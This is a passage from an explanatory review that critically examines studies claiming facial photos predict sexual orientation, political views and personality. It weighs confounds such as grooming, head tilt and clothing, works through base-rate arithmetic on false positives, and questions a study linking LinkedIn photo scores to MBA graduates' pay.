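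Dawei Wang ran a similar test without that confound. He covered the centre of every photo with a rectangle, enlarged it in steps, and refitted the classifier each time. With nothing covered and each person's scores averaged, the AUC was 70% for women and 66% for men. With half of each picture covered, enough to hide most of the face, it fell to 62% and 60%. With only a thin border left, making up 3.3% of the picture, it was 54% and 57%.

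Dawei Wang called the effects with half the picture covered "huge" and reported a Cohen's d of 2.3 for women. Cohen's d normally measures the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and an AUC of 62% corresponds to a gap of only 0.43 under the usual bell-curve conversion. The effect is real but much smaller than "huge" suggests. The refitted classifiers show what information the photos' borders contain, but the original model may have used little of it.

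He then compared the brightness of the photos. Gay men's photos were brighter than straight men's and lesbians' were darker than straight women's, and in each case the background differed about as much as the face. This undermines the idea that testosterone explains the skin tones in the averaged faces, since hormones might darken skin but can't darken the background.

### Tests of particular cues

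Neither replication found one cue that accounts for the predictions. Dawei Wang used Face++ to score each photo on twelve features, including smiling, other expressions, glasses and head angle. A classifier with only these twelve scores reached 61% for women and 55% for men. Smiling was the most useful feature, at 58% and 54%, because straight people smiled more. The list left out make-up, beards and hairstyles, so a classifier with a fuller list would probably have done better.

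Beards explain little of Leuner's result for men. In the sample, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair. When Leuner retrained the network on a set in which half of each group had it, the AUC fell only from 68% to 67%.

The same test for glasses also left the AUC at 67% among the men, but it is less informative because 20% of both gay and straight men wore glasses to begin with, so there was no difference to remove. Among the women, 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women wore glasses, but Leuner couldn't run the test because too few straight women wore them.

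Leuner also tested six portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had made of themselves. Each of the three people was styled once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay, with changes to glasses, beard or make-up and camera height. The network, the distances-only model and the blurred-photo model each gave a person's two portraits the same label. Kosinski's side can fairly cite this as evidence against the simplest version of the grooming explanation, but the test involved only three people, and a score can change a lot without crossing the cut-off between two labels. The blurred-photo model, which has no information about face shape, also gave matching labels, perhaps because, as Leuner noted, the portraits had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes.

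Leuner's results also weaken the argument based on the outline of the face. The outline was at least as informative as any other part of the face in the original study, but it was among the worst predictors in Leuner's data, where the eyes were the best predictor for women and the eyes and eyebrows for men. If hormones affected the jaw, the outline should be a more consistent predictor across the two studies.

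### The original authors' replies

In their *Author Note*, last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people differ in grooming. They point out that the lesbians in their data wore less eye make-up and smiled less, and that straight men and lesbians more often wore baseball caps. They claim that face shape differs as well, and give several reasons.

One argument against self-presentation as the explanation is that dating photos are not unusually revealing. The model did about as well on Facebook photos, and people who judged the dating photos did no better than people in earlier studies who judged standardised ones. Neither result rules out self-presentation. People choose their Facebook photos too, and Kosinski himself holds that software finds cues that people miss.

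Kosinski and Wang also argue that a network trained to recognise the same person in different photos must rely mainly on fixed features. This is partly true, as tests by Keles and colleagues showed that such a network makes little use of hair and brightness when predicting impressions. But White's classifiers detected smiles and head direction using VGG-Face, and Dawei Wang's classifiers predicted sexual orientation from the edge of the picture.

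Their heat maps show that the model responded to the face and not the background. Eyeshadow, glasses, beards and smiles are also on the face, so the maps don't rule them out as cues. The maps are compatible with Dawei Wang's results, because he tested new classifiers on altered photos.

The *Author Note* is more cautious about hormones than the paper was. Kosinski and Wang write that they did not set out to study the origins of sexual orientation and that their findings don't prove the hormone theory. They still treat the match between the theory and the averaged faces as evidence that the classifier is valid. But differences in camera height and grooming also predict much of the same pattern, which weakens that evidence.

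Experiments with human judges give the face-shape explanation some independent support. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences* counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people guessed sexual orientation from faces or facial features better than chance. However, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite other work in which people did no better than chance when photographers controlled pose, lighting, glasses and make-up. Dawei Wang thinks dating photos can't answer the question and researchers should use standardised photographs, as Kosinski and colleagues later did when studying political orientation.

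The critics have not answered Kosinski and Wang's reply about privacy, which is that gay people are still exposed even if all the signal comes from grooming and lifestyle, because many of these choices are unconscious and hard to give up.

### Signals without their setting

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to how the experiments frame the question. "Gaydar" originally meant gay people's skill at recognising one another through dress, voice, posture and conversation while staying inconspicuous to everyone else. Experiments that show isolated faces, half of them of gay people, and allow only two answers remove most of what that skill involved. The researchers may then mistake what remains for a natural property of gay faces.

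Gelman and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Tabak and Zayas, in which 24 students judged sexual orientation from 400 faces. The experimenters excluded anyone with glasses, make-up or a beard, and removed the hair and ears from the pictures. The students were right 60% of the time. Gelman and colleagues accept that figure but point out that the pictures still showed expressions, which people can use to signal who they are.

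The objection is stronger for a dating site, where the users had declared their orientation and wanted others to notice it. A model trained on their photos learns how openly gay people present themselves to possible partners. It may work much less well on people who hide their orientation, who have the most to lose from exposure.

Gelman and colleagues do not dismiss the classification results, but propose comparing them with results for other pairs of groups, such as the users of two different straight dating sites. If a classifier could tell those users apart as easily as it tells gay people from straight people, we could infer much less about sexual orientation from the accuracy of Leuner's model.

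### How many of the people flagged are gay?

Another part of the missing context is that gay people are a small minority outside the experiment. Suppose the model has an AUC of 81% and the scores for gay and straight men follow bell curves of the same width. The averages are then √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.81) ≈ 1.24 standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. A cut-off halfway between the averages is 0.62 standard deviations from each, so it labels about 73% of each group correctly.

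Now apply it to 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay, the 7% that Kosinski and Wang use. The model flags 51 of the 70 gay men. It also flags 27% of the 930 straight men, which is 249 people. Of the 300 men flagged, 51 are gay, or 17%. Gelman and colleagues write the general formula as

P(gay | flagged) = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

where p is the share of gay people, α the share of gay people whom the model labels correctly, and β the same for straight people. Even with α and β at 90%, the result is only 27% if p is 4%.

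Kosinski and Wang reply that a user can choose a stricter cut-off. In their example, with five photos per man and an AUC of 91%, 47 of the 100 highest-scoring men are gay, as are nine of the top ten. But a cut-off at the top 100 misses the other 23 of the 70 gay men. With one photo per man and an AUC of 81%, the bell-curve assumptions give about 30 gay men in the top 100.

So such a model can't establish that a particular man is gay, but it could still do harm. At the halfway cut-off, gay men appear in the flagged group at more than twice the normal rate, which might be enough for a police force that wanted a list of people to investigate. The 249 straight men on the list would be in danger too. Leuner counted at least eight countries where homosexuality or homosexual acts can carry the death penalty.

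All these figures assume that the model performs as well on the target population as it did on dating photos, and nobody in these studies tested it on identity cards or street cameras. Dawei Wang warned that masking the face fails to protect people, but with half the picture covered, his model did only slightly better than chance. Its AUC for men was 60%. At the halfway cut-off, about 9% of the men flagged would be gay, compared with 7% of men picked at random.

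## Can political views be predicted once pose, expression and clothing are held fixed?

The sexual-orientation classifiers learned from photos that people had chosen themselves. Studies of political views have also used photos that researchers took under fixed conditions. Three studies, from 2021, 2023 and 2024, controlled pose, expression and clothing more and more tightly.

### Measuring the obvious cues

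Kosinski could not control how people posed in his 2021 study, but he measured some aspects of their poses. Besides the dating-site photos, he had photos of 108,018 American Facebook users, whose politics he labelled more strictly. To count as conservative, users had to describe themselves as conservative or Republican, agree that they tended to vote for conservative candidates, and disagree that they tended to vote for liberal ones. The model predicted these users' politics with an AUC of 73%, compared with 66% for predictions based on their answers to a 100-question personality test.

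When he matched these users on age, gender and ethnicity, as he had the dating-site users, the AUC fell only to 71%. The overall AUC after matching was 69%, so demographic differences explain only a small part of the result.

Kosinski then tested how well such cues alone predicted political views in the Facebook photos. Face++ estimated head angle in three directions, the strength of five emotions, and whether the person wore glasses. A separate classifier detected facial hair. Head angle alone gave 58% accuracy, expression 57%, and facial hair and glasses 51–52%. All the cues together reached 59%. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly, and looked surprised more often and disgusted less often.

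The gap between 59% and 73% suggests that the model used more than these cues, but it isn't evidence that the rest came from the shape of the face. The five emotions did not include happiness, and the list of cues left out make-up, hairstyle, lighting, camera distance and picture quality. The measurements were also imprecise. When two assistants rated expression and head angle in 300 of the photos, their ratings correlated with the program's estimates at 0.72 on average.

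Weak cues can also add up to a strong prediction. An AUC of 59% corresponds to a gap of 0.32 standard deviations between the two groups, and 73% to a gap of 0.87. If several cues follow bell curves and are unrelated to one another, the squares of their gaps add up. Since 0.87² is about seven times 0.32², seven unrelated sets of cues, each as weak as the one Kosinski measured, would be enough for 73%. Profile photos may not contain that many, but a baseline of 59% does little to rule out such cues as the explanation for the model's accuracy. Kosinski accepts this, and writes that better measurements of more such features "could fully account" for it.

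### Shirt collars in Danish campaign photos

Rasmussen and colleagues studied photos that about 3,300 candidates in Denmark's 2017 municipal elections had given to the national broadcaster. They labelled each candidate left-wing or right-wing by party. They cropped the photos to the face, rotated them so that every head was level, and converted them to greyscale, because red stands for the left in Denmark and blue for the right. They then took an image network trained on other pictures and trained it further on these photos, separately for men and women.

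Even after the first crop, the heat maps for men highlighted the shirt collar, so Rasmussen and colleagues cropped the men's photos again to show only the face and retrained the network. Its accuracy for men fell from 65% to 61%, which matched its accuracy for women. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, AUC fell from about 71% to about 65%.

The size of this fall in accuracy is uncertain because the test photos showed fewer than 500 people, men and women together, which gives each accuracy figure a margin of error of at least four points. Kosinski had also used software to crop the photos in his earlier work, so they may have shown collars too. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, nobody had yet used heat maps to check a classifier of political left and right.

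Rasmussen and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with features that other software measured in the same faces. The happier a face looked, the more likely the network was to classify it as right-wing, with a correlation of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women, or about 3% of the variation in the predictions. Attractiveness correlated with a right-wing prediction at 0.11 for women and hardly at all for men. The width of men's faces relative to their height, a common measure of masculinity, was unrelated to the predictions.

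They treat attractiveness as facial morphology, which is questionable. Their attractiveness scores came from a network trained on people's ratings of photos, and a smile or make-up can raise those ratings. The correlation for women could therefore come from self-presentation.

When applied to members of the Danish parliament, the finished network correctly labelled 61% of the women and 57% of the men, so it had learned something that holds for more than one set of politicians. It may not hold for voters, because parties and voters choose politicians partly by their looks. If right-wing voters prefer a certain kind of face, right-wing politicians will tend to have it even if right-wing voters don't.

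### Photographs taken in a laboratory

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, used standardised photographs of 591 people who were not politicians. The participants, whose average age was 22, were recruited at a private university in 2018 and 2019.

Participants wore a black T-shirt over their clothes, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair, and wiped their faces until a fresh wipe came away clean. A headband, ties and pins held back their hair. They sat upright with the camera level with their eyes, kept their chin at a right angle to the body, breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces. The photographers checked that the head wasn't turned to one side by making sure both ears looked the same size. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis then chose the best photo of each person.

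The participants answered five questions about how they vote and how liberal or conservative they are. Kosinski and colleagues removed the part of these scores that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. They turned each photo into a face descriptor of 256 numbers, then predicted each person's score with a linear model fitted to everyone else. The predictions correlated with the adjusted scores at 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.30.

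A correlation of 0.22 is well above chance, but the predictions are poor. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in political views. Guessing the average for every participant would give a typical error of 1 standard deviation, and the model's typical error was 0.976 standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, the correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 62.5%, or about 59% of individuals labelled correctly. Kosinski and colleagues point out that job interviews predict success at work no better, with a correlation of 0.20, and they accept that their model can't establish what any one person believes.

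Self-presentation may not explain the gap between 62.5% and the 68–71% that American profile photos gave after matching, because the profile-photo models were trained on far more people. A model trained on 591 faces will miss many weak patterns. The laboratory sample also contained few conservatives. Of the 589 participants who answered a question about party, 341 were Democrats and 49 were Republicans. For these and other reasons, Kosinski and colleagues think that 0.22 is too low. It would be fairer to compare the laboratory model with one trained on profile photos of the same 591 people.

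### People who judged the same photographs

Kosinski and colleagues also report that people could predict political views from the laboratory photos, with a correlation of 0.21. This claim is much weaker than the one about the model. They recruited 1,026 online workers whose answers they could use, each of whom judged up to five faces, and then averaged the judgments of each face. The correlation depends heavily on how many judgments go into the average:

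| Judgments averaged per face | Faces with that many | Correlation with actual views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 549 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 375 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 145 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 94 | 0.16 |
| 13 | 59 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.00 |

The reported 0.21 is the highest of fifteen results. Averaging judgments helps because people's errors partly cancel out, but the gain is limited. If each judgment has a small correlation r with the truth and people's errors are unrelated, the average of k judgments has a correlation of about r√k. With r = 0.02 and k = 11, that is only 0.07. The correlation is even lower if people's errors resemble one another.

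The 0.02 is uncertain, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.10, so the true figure for eleven judges could be 0.21. But much of that 0.21 is probably due to luck in which 145 faces received eleven judgments. The study did not detect that a single person looking at one of these photos did any better than guessing.

### From students to politicians

Kosinski and colleagues also took the model they had fitted to the white participants and tested it on official portraits of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13, or an AUC of about 57%. The correlation was 0.15 for the Americans and Canadians and 0.08 for the British. It was 0.12 among women and 0.10 among men, so differences between men and women don't fully explain the result.

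The model's success on parliamentary portraits is useful evidence, because a quirk of the laboratory sessions would not carry over to them. Kosinski and colleagues argue that the model must have learned about stable features, since it had little chance to learn about grooming or expression from photos in which these were fixed. Their argument works only if the laboratory fixed everything except those features.

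### Could a tilt of the head explain the result?

Andrews and colleagues think the study did not hold head pose fixed. According to them, the model relied mostly on the jawline, the nostrils, the angle of the eyebrows and the corners of the lips, which are also the areas that change most when the head tips forward. They found the same pattern in the average faces, where the liberals had lower noses and lips and smaller chins, as if their heads had tipped slightly forward, and the conservatives showed the reverse. They also doubt that a typical 19-year-old can hold the chin at exactly 90 degrees when asked.

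The geometry supports them. Suppose a point on the face is at height y above the pivot on which the head nods, and a distance z in front of it. To a distant camera, a forward nod through an angle θ moves the point to height

y cos θ − z sin θ

The nose and lips are further forward than the eyes, so they appear to move down relative to the eyes when the head nods. If the tip of the nose is 3 cm further forward than the eyes, a five-degree nod lowers it by two to three millimetres. Nodding also affects the one facial measurement that Kosinski and colleagues linked to politics. They divided the height of the lower face by the distance between the pupils, and a nod changes the apparent height but not the distance.

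People mistake the tilt of a head for the shape of a face. PsyPost's *Tilting your head can affect judgments of your attractiveness and dominance* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants rated five male and five female faces at different angles. The men looked more masculine as their heads tilted up, and the women looked more feminine as their heads tilted down.

The laboratory precautions mostly guarded against the head turning left or right. Ears of equal size show that the head isn't turned, but they reveal little about whether it is raised or lowered. Kosinski and colleagues also averaged each image's descriptor with that of its mirror image. This cancels a turn to one side but not a nod, because a lowered head is still lowered in the mirror image. Only the instruction about the chin and the photographers' checks by eye controlled nodding.

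The argument from the heat map is weaker. To make the map, Kosinski and colleagues masked one small square at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They list the groove above the upper lip, the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Only the eyebrows and the mouth are clearly on both lists. These areas would also matter to a model that used face shape or a trace of expression, so the map can't distinguish between the explanations.

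If head tilt were the model's only cue, it would have to correlate with political views at 0.22 or more, since a model can't predict politics from tilt better than tilt itself does. Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge that head orientation might have played some role, but doubt that it was substantial, because its correlation with politics in profile photos was only 0.10. The 58% that head angle reached among Facebook users corresponds to a slightly higher correlation, about 0.14.

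This makes head tilt unlikely to explain the whole result, but doesn't rule it out. People pose deliberately for profile photos, which could hide a habitual posture that shows up in laboratory photos. If conservatives tend to hold their chins a little higher, the correlation between tilt and political views might be stronger in the laboratory than on Facebook.

The size of the lower face alone correlated with political views at 0.11, which accounts for a quarter as much variation as the full model's 0.22. Adding it to the model did not improve the predictions, so the descriptors already contained that information. Even if the differences in lower-face size came entirely from people tilting their heads up or down, they would leave most of the model's accuracy unexplained. Head tilt could also account for the rest, though, because a network can detect it from the nose, the eyes and the shading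 as well as the chin.

The result with politicians doesn't settle the question either. Thomas, Loetscher and colleagues examined 1,538 official portraits from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and found that conservatives more often showed the left cheek while liberals more often faced forward. Pose therefore differs by party in the kind of photo the laboratory model was tested on. To use this difference, the model would have had to learn a similar pattern of sideways turns from photos of students who were all supposed to face forward. That seems unlikely, but a weak cue could be enough to produce a correlation as small as 0.13.

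Head tilt probably explains some of the 0.22 correlation, but there is no good evidence that it explains all of it. The researchers could settle the dispute by using software to estimate how far each head is tilted up or down in the 591 photos. They could then test how well tilt predicts politics and how much accuracy remains among people with the same tilt. For new photos, Andrews and colleagues suggest a bite bar, which holds the jaw still and gives everyone the same mouth position. Kosinski and colleagues suggest three-dimensional scans.

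### A stable feature need not be an inborn one

Andrews and colleagues add that even a bite bar would not justify a conclusion about biology. They say Kosinski and colleagues hold that liberals are biologically disposed to have small chins, but this is stronger than what Kosinski and colleagues' paper says. The paper describes three ways in which a face and political views could become linked. Other people may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person becomes dominant. Genes, hormones or family circumstances may affect both the face and the views. Political views and the habits that go with them may also change the face, as when years of smiling leave wrinkles.

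The paper has no test that distinguishes these routes, and ancestry could still be a confound. Kosinski and colleagues recorded ethnicity only as white or not white. When they repeated the analysis on the 436 participants whom three assistants all judged to be white, the correlation was again 0.22. But white Americans have ancestors from many places, and both facial features and voting habits may vary with ancestry. A model could then predict political views from real differences in face shape that have nothing to do with how those views form.

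### Does it matter for privacy which cue the model uses?

In his 2021 paper, Kosinski repeated the privacy argument that he and Wang had made about sexual orientation. He argued that it matters little whether a cue is innate or passing, because few people could constantly maintain a different expression or head angle. In an interview with Simmons (2021) for Stanford's business school, he added that hiding a cue would work only briefly. If liberals began to wear cowboy hats, the algorithm would misclassify the first few and then learn to ignore hats.

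He is right that when an employer rejects someone because of such a score, the harm is the same whether the score came from the person's jaw or their collar. The threat also extends beyond research. Nyckel's *Identify political party by headshot with one API call* offers a ready-made classifier that sorts headshots into two categories, though its availability is not evidence that it works.

But the argument about cowboy hats assumes that someone keeps retraining the model on new photos with known political labels. A finished product may keep using the old cues for years. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore think that people would benefit from knowing which parts of their photos could affect their chances of a job. Some of these, such as a man's collar, are easy to change before applying.

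The source of the signal also determines where a model is dangerous, so it matters for privacy, though less than it does for the meaning of the score. A model that relies on how people pose for their own profiles should do worse on passport photos and security camera footage, where people have less choice of pose. One that relies on stable features could work in those places too. Kosinski and colleagues make this point when they write that their laboratory result leaves people with less control over their privacy than earlier studies had implied.

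Kosinski's position on this question has changed. When Simmons asked him in 2021 about the comparison with physiognomy, he answered that "we're not really talking about faces here", but about images that also reflect self-presentation, image quality and head orientation. That is a good defence of the profile-photo study, but it means the 72% can't be called a measure of how political views show in a face. Kosinski can't use the same defence for the 2024 study, because it makes a claim about stable features. The evidence for that claim is a correlation of 0.22 in one group of 591 young people, and some of that correlation may come from how they held their heads.

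## What do models that score personality from photographs measure?

Employers can buy software that scores job applicants on the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure these traits with questionnaires, so a researcher who has photos and questionnaire answers from the same people can check how well a model's scores agree with the answers.

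Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, made this check with Russian-speaking adults who responded to adverts on social networks. The volunteers answered 75 questions and uploaded photos of themselves in return for a free personality report. The researchers asked for good light, a neutral expression, no make-up and a direct look at the camera. Removing careless answers and unsuitable photos left 12,447 people and 31,367 photos.

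One network turned each greyscale face into 128 numbers, and a second network predicted the five questionnaire scores from those numbers. Kachur and colleagues trained separate models for men and women and tested them on 1,245 new people, averaging the predictions for each person's photos. The predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores as follows:

| Trait | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 |
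| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 |

All ten correlations are clearly above zero. These labels are also better than the website votes Chen and colleagues used, because they come from the people in the photos. The researchers' affiliations include two companies, AIPictor in Moscow and BestFitMe in London, so some of them may have had a commercial interest in the result.

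### What a correlation of 0.2 means for one person

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation in a trait. Kosinski and colleagues' laboratory model accounted for slightly more of the variation in political views.

The result can also be put in terms of pairs. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the model puts two random people in the right order with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

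where r is the correlation. This gives 56% for r = 0.2. For the average correlation in the study, 0.243, it gives the 58% that Kachur and colleagues report.

Suppose an employer wants people in the top fifth for conscientiousness and picks the fifth of applicants with the highest predicted scores. With a correlation of 0.2, about 28% of those picked would be in the top fifth, compared with 20% if the employer picked at random. With a correlation of 0.36, the highest in the study, the share would be about 36%. The model would help a little with a large pool of applicants, but most of the people picked would still be outside the top fifth.

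Kachur and colleagues point out that human judges aren't much better. In earlier research, the correlation with people's own answers about their personality ranged from −0.01 to 0.29 for strangers' ratings and from 0.30 to 0.49 for ratings by relatives and colleagues. They conclude that their network outperforms the average stranger, which may be true, but they are comparing results from different studies with different people and questionnaires.

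### Cues in the volunteers' photos

The screening could have let through many hidden cues. Kachur and colleagues kept photos in which the head was turned by up to 30 degrees or nodded by up to 15, even though a five-degree nod visibly shifts the nose and chin. They accept that the effects of angle, make-up and slight expressions are "inseparable from those of static facial features" in their data, and suggest treating a photo that someone takes and shares as behaviour.

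Conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict. Kachur and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason, that faces should show the traits that matter most for cooperation. Two simpler explanations are possible, and neither requires a link between personality and the shape of the face. Conscientious people tend to follow instructions, so a well-lit face with a neutral expression and no make-up could itself be a sign of conscientiousness. Conscientiousness also tends to rise with age, and the correlations pool people aged 18 to 60, so a network that only estimated people's ages would have some success.

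Kachur and colleagues also list results from an earlier study by Hu and colleagues, who used three-dimensional scans of 405 men and 429 women taken under controlled conditions. The scans predicted conscientiousness at 0.21 for men and −0.06 for women. Since the volunteers' photos gave 0.34 for women, much of the signal in those photos may come from something other than face shape. This is only weak evidence, because Hu and colleagues had far fewer faces to learn from. In the studies that Kachur and colleagues review, personality also tended to be easier to predict from photos taken under controlled conditions than from selfies, which hints at the opposite.

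### Scoring 96,909 business graduates

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2026), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues applied the Russian model to LinkedIn photos and asked whether the scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predict careers. For a detailed draft published in March 2025, they started with 235,930 people who had finished a full-time MBA at one of 110 leading American business schools between 2000 and 2023. Of these, 146,326 had a profile photo. The software rejected some photos, for example because the light was too uneven or the face too small. They then kept only people whose first job was in the United States, which left 70,593 men and 26,316 women.

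The study of graduates used a newer version of the model, which Kachur's team had trained on 128,453 people. None of the graduates took a personality test for the study, so nobody knows how well the scores describe them. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* criticised the study for this. The correlations of 0.14 to 0.36 come from Russian volunteers with neutral faces, and may not hold for American professionals, many of whom smile in their profile photos.

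The men's scores give reason for caution. The table compares how strongly three pairs of traits correlate in the Russian men's questionnaires, in the model's scores for those men, and in its scores for the male graduates.

| Pair of traits, men only | Russian questionnaires | Scores from Russian photos | Scores from LinkedIn photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
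| Conscientiousness and openness | −0.12 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.74 |

Among the Russian men, agreeable people tended to be conscientious, and the model's scores reflected this. Among the male graduates, however, the faces it rated as agreeable tended to get low scores for conscientiousness. Business school selection could have changed how these traits correlate, and the newer version of the model may behave differently. But the female graduates were also selected by business schools, and their scores for the two traits still correlated at 0.51, close to the 0.59 for Russian women. The men's scores may therefore mean something different on LinkedIn than in the original study. The 0.74 correlation between extraversion and openness also makes it hard to tell which trait is responsible for a result.

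Guenzel and colleagues checked their results indirectly by comparing the signs and relative sizes with those in earlier questionnaire research, and found some agreement. For example, conscientiousness was associated with attending a higher-ranked school, and extraversion with attending a lower-ranked one. But this check is loose. Agreeableness predicted a higher-ranked school for men and a lower-ranked one for women, and the two earlier education studies they used also disagreed about agreeableness. Conscientiousness was associated with faster pay growth among men but slower growth among women.

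### The pay gap

Guenzel and colleagues' main result is about pay in the first job after the MBA. They used a regression to weight the five personality scores so that the weighted sum predicted pay as well as possible, then compared the fifth of people with the highest sums to the fifth with the lowest. They call the top fifth's personalities "desirable", which only means that the scores were associated with higher pay in the same data.

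| What the regression controls for | Gap, men | Gap, women |
|---|---|---|
| Year of graduation | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| The above and race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| The above, photo features and attractiveness | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| The above and age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| The above and business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

For men, the gap fell by more than half when the regression included the photo features and attractiveness. Much of what the men's scores had predicted therefore overlapped with a few things that other software could measure in the same photos. This overlap could reflect face shape as well as self-presentation, since the shape of a face affects how attractive and how old a person looks.

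A gap of 8.4% is meaningful as an average, but it is little help in predicting an individual's pay. The middle half of the men had first-job pay between $89,009 and $178,774. Pay varies so much that a man from the top fifth of scores would earn more than a man from the bottom fifth only about 54% of the time. The scores also accounted for just 0.1% of the variation in the rank of the men's business schools, and 1.2% for women. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of variation in careers remains unexplained, but argue that employers already use other weak predictors, such as school rank.

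The paper's comparison of personality with attractiveness is misleading because it uses two different scales. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on attractiveness had 1.4% higher pay, which the paper calls substantially smaller than the 4.3% for personality. But the 4.3% compares the top and bottom fifths, whose averages are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on a bell curve. On that scale, the gap for attractiveness is 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9%, which is almost the same. For women, the gap is larger for personality, at 4.7% compared with about 2% for attractiveness.

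Some of the other gaps could be due to chance. The weights are fitted to the data, so even five columns of random numbers would produce a gap between the top and bottom fifths. On average, that gap would be about six times the standard error of a single weight. For first-job pay it would be about 1% for men and 2% for women, so chance can't explain the main result. For pay growth over the next five years, Guenzel and colleagues report gaps of 2.2% for men and 2.4% for women, and random scores would give nearly 2% and 3%. In a smaller sample from top business schools, they report gaps of 22% for men and 16% for women, and random scores would give roughly 14% and 17%.

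### Estimated pay

Guenzel and colleagues used estimated pay, not actual earnings. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, estimated pay from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, using public sources such as visa applications and job adverts. Two graduates who match on all of these get the same estimate even if one negotiated a much higher salary, so the pay gap reflects differences in the kinds of jobs people held.

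In the 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues report for the first time that people tend to enter occupations where their traits are valued, and earn higher wages when their traits fit the occupation. If the wages are still estimates, the second finding can't show that employers pay a well-matched person more than a colleague in the same position. The 2025 draft partly separated these effects by comparing people within the same detailed occupation, which reduced the gap from 4.3% to 2.8% for men and from 4.7% to 4.2% for women. The remaining gap could come from differences in employer, city or seniority.

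The largest gap in the draft is in how long graduates stayed at their first employer, which doesn't depend on estimated pay. Men in the top fifth stayed 20% longer, and women 37% longer. But someone who neglects their LinkedIn profile will seem to have stayed in the same job for years, and may also have an older or less polished photo.

### Which cues did the controls cover?

The regressions controlled for blur in the photo, glasses, facial expression (including how much the person smiled), the probability that the photo had been retouched, and whether the lighting had been adjusted. They also included software estimates of the person's apparent age and attractiveness.

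The list leaves out head angle, make-up, hairstyle, facial hair, camera distance, clothing and background. Cropping removes most of the clothing and background, but a graduate who hires a photographer also gets flattering light and a good angle, and the model can detect both in the face. In slides from February 2025, Guenzel and colleagues say that clothes, make-up, haircut, resolution and expression barely affect the scores.

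The draft describes a test of expression in which the researchers scored laboratory photos of 65 people, each with a neutral and a happy face. For every trait, the variance within a person was less than a third of the variance between people. The researchers conclude that the method is stable, but expression could still have a large effect. If that ratio were just under a third, the scores for two photos of the same person would typically differ by about 0.8 of the standard deviation between people. A smile could then move someone from the middle of the group to well above or below it.

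The data also included two photos of each of 273 people, one from LinkedIn and one from a business school's photo directory, taken on average eight years before the LinkedIn photo. Predicting the LinkedIn scores from the directory scores gave slopes between 0.57 and 0.69. This is good evidence that the scores aren't just noise, but the consistency could come from habits of grooming and posing, which can also last for years.

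The draft also reports slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 when the fitted line must pass through zero. These slopes are little evidence that the scores are related. The scores average about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so two unrelated sets of such scores would give a slope of 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.95.

### Why might the scores predict careers?

Guenzel and colleagues suggest that genes, hormones and other people's expectations could link faces to personality, much as Kosinski and colleagues suggested for political views. Guenzel and colleagues' draft leaves the mechanism to other researchers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* adds that how people present themselves in photos can reflect their traits. If any of these links is strong enough, the scores could predict careers because they measure personality.

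Effort and money could produce the same result even if the shape of the face carried no information. An ambitious graduate may spend more time choosing a photo, and one with a well-paid job can afford a photographer. The men finished their MBAs at about 30, but software judged them to be 34 on average in their photos, so many of the photos probably date from after the first job began. If a bank photographed its new staff, their photos would look alike, and the model could then appear to predict who works there.

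The scores may also reflect class. Richer people looked different in the dating photos Bjornsdottir and Rule used, and graduates from richer families may look different in their LinkedIn photos too. Family connections may also help these graduates get better jobs. The regressions include race and business school, but not parents' income.

Finally, the scores could predict careers because employers favor people who look a certain way. Suppose recruiters prefer people who look outgoing, and the model gives those people high scores for extraversion. Its scores will then predict who gets the better jobs, even if people who look outgoing are no more outgoing than anyone else.

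Employers seem to reward attractiveness. *When Does Beauty Pay?* finds that attractive MBA graduates had a career advantage of 2.4% over 15 years, worth $2,508 a year. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness, but not for how competent, confident or friendly a person looked, which recruiters may also care about.

A company that tests a hiring product against its own records can be misled. If its managers have always promoted people who look confident, a score that reflects a confident look will predict promotion, and the product will seem to work. If the company then hires by the score, looks will have even more influence on who gets ahead.

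### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a personality questionnaire for some of the graduates. If the photo scores predict pay because they measure personality, they should predict it much less well once the regression includes the questionnaire answers. If they predict it equally well, personality is probably not the reason.

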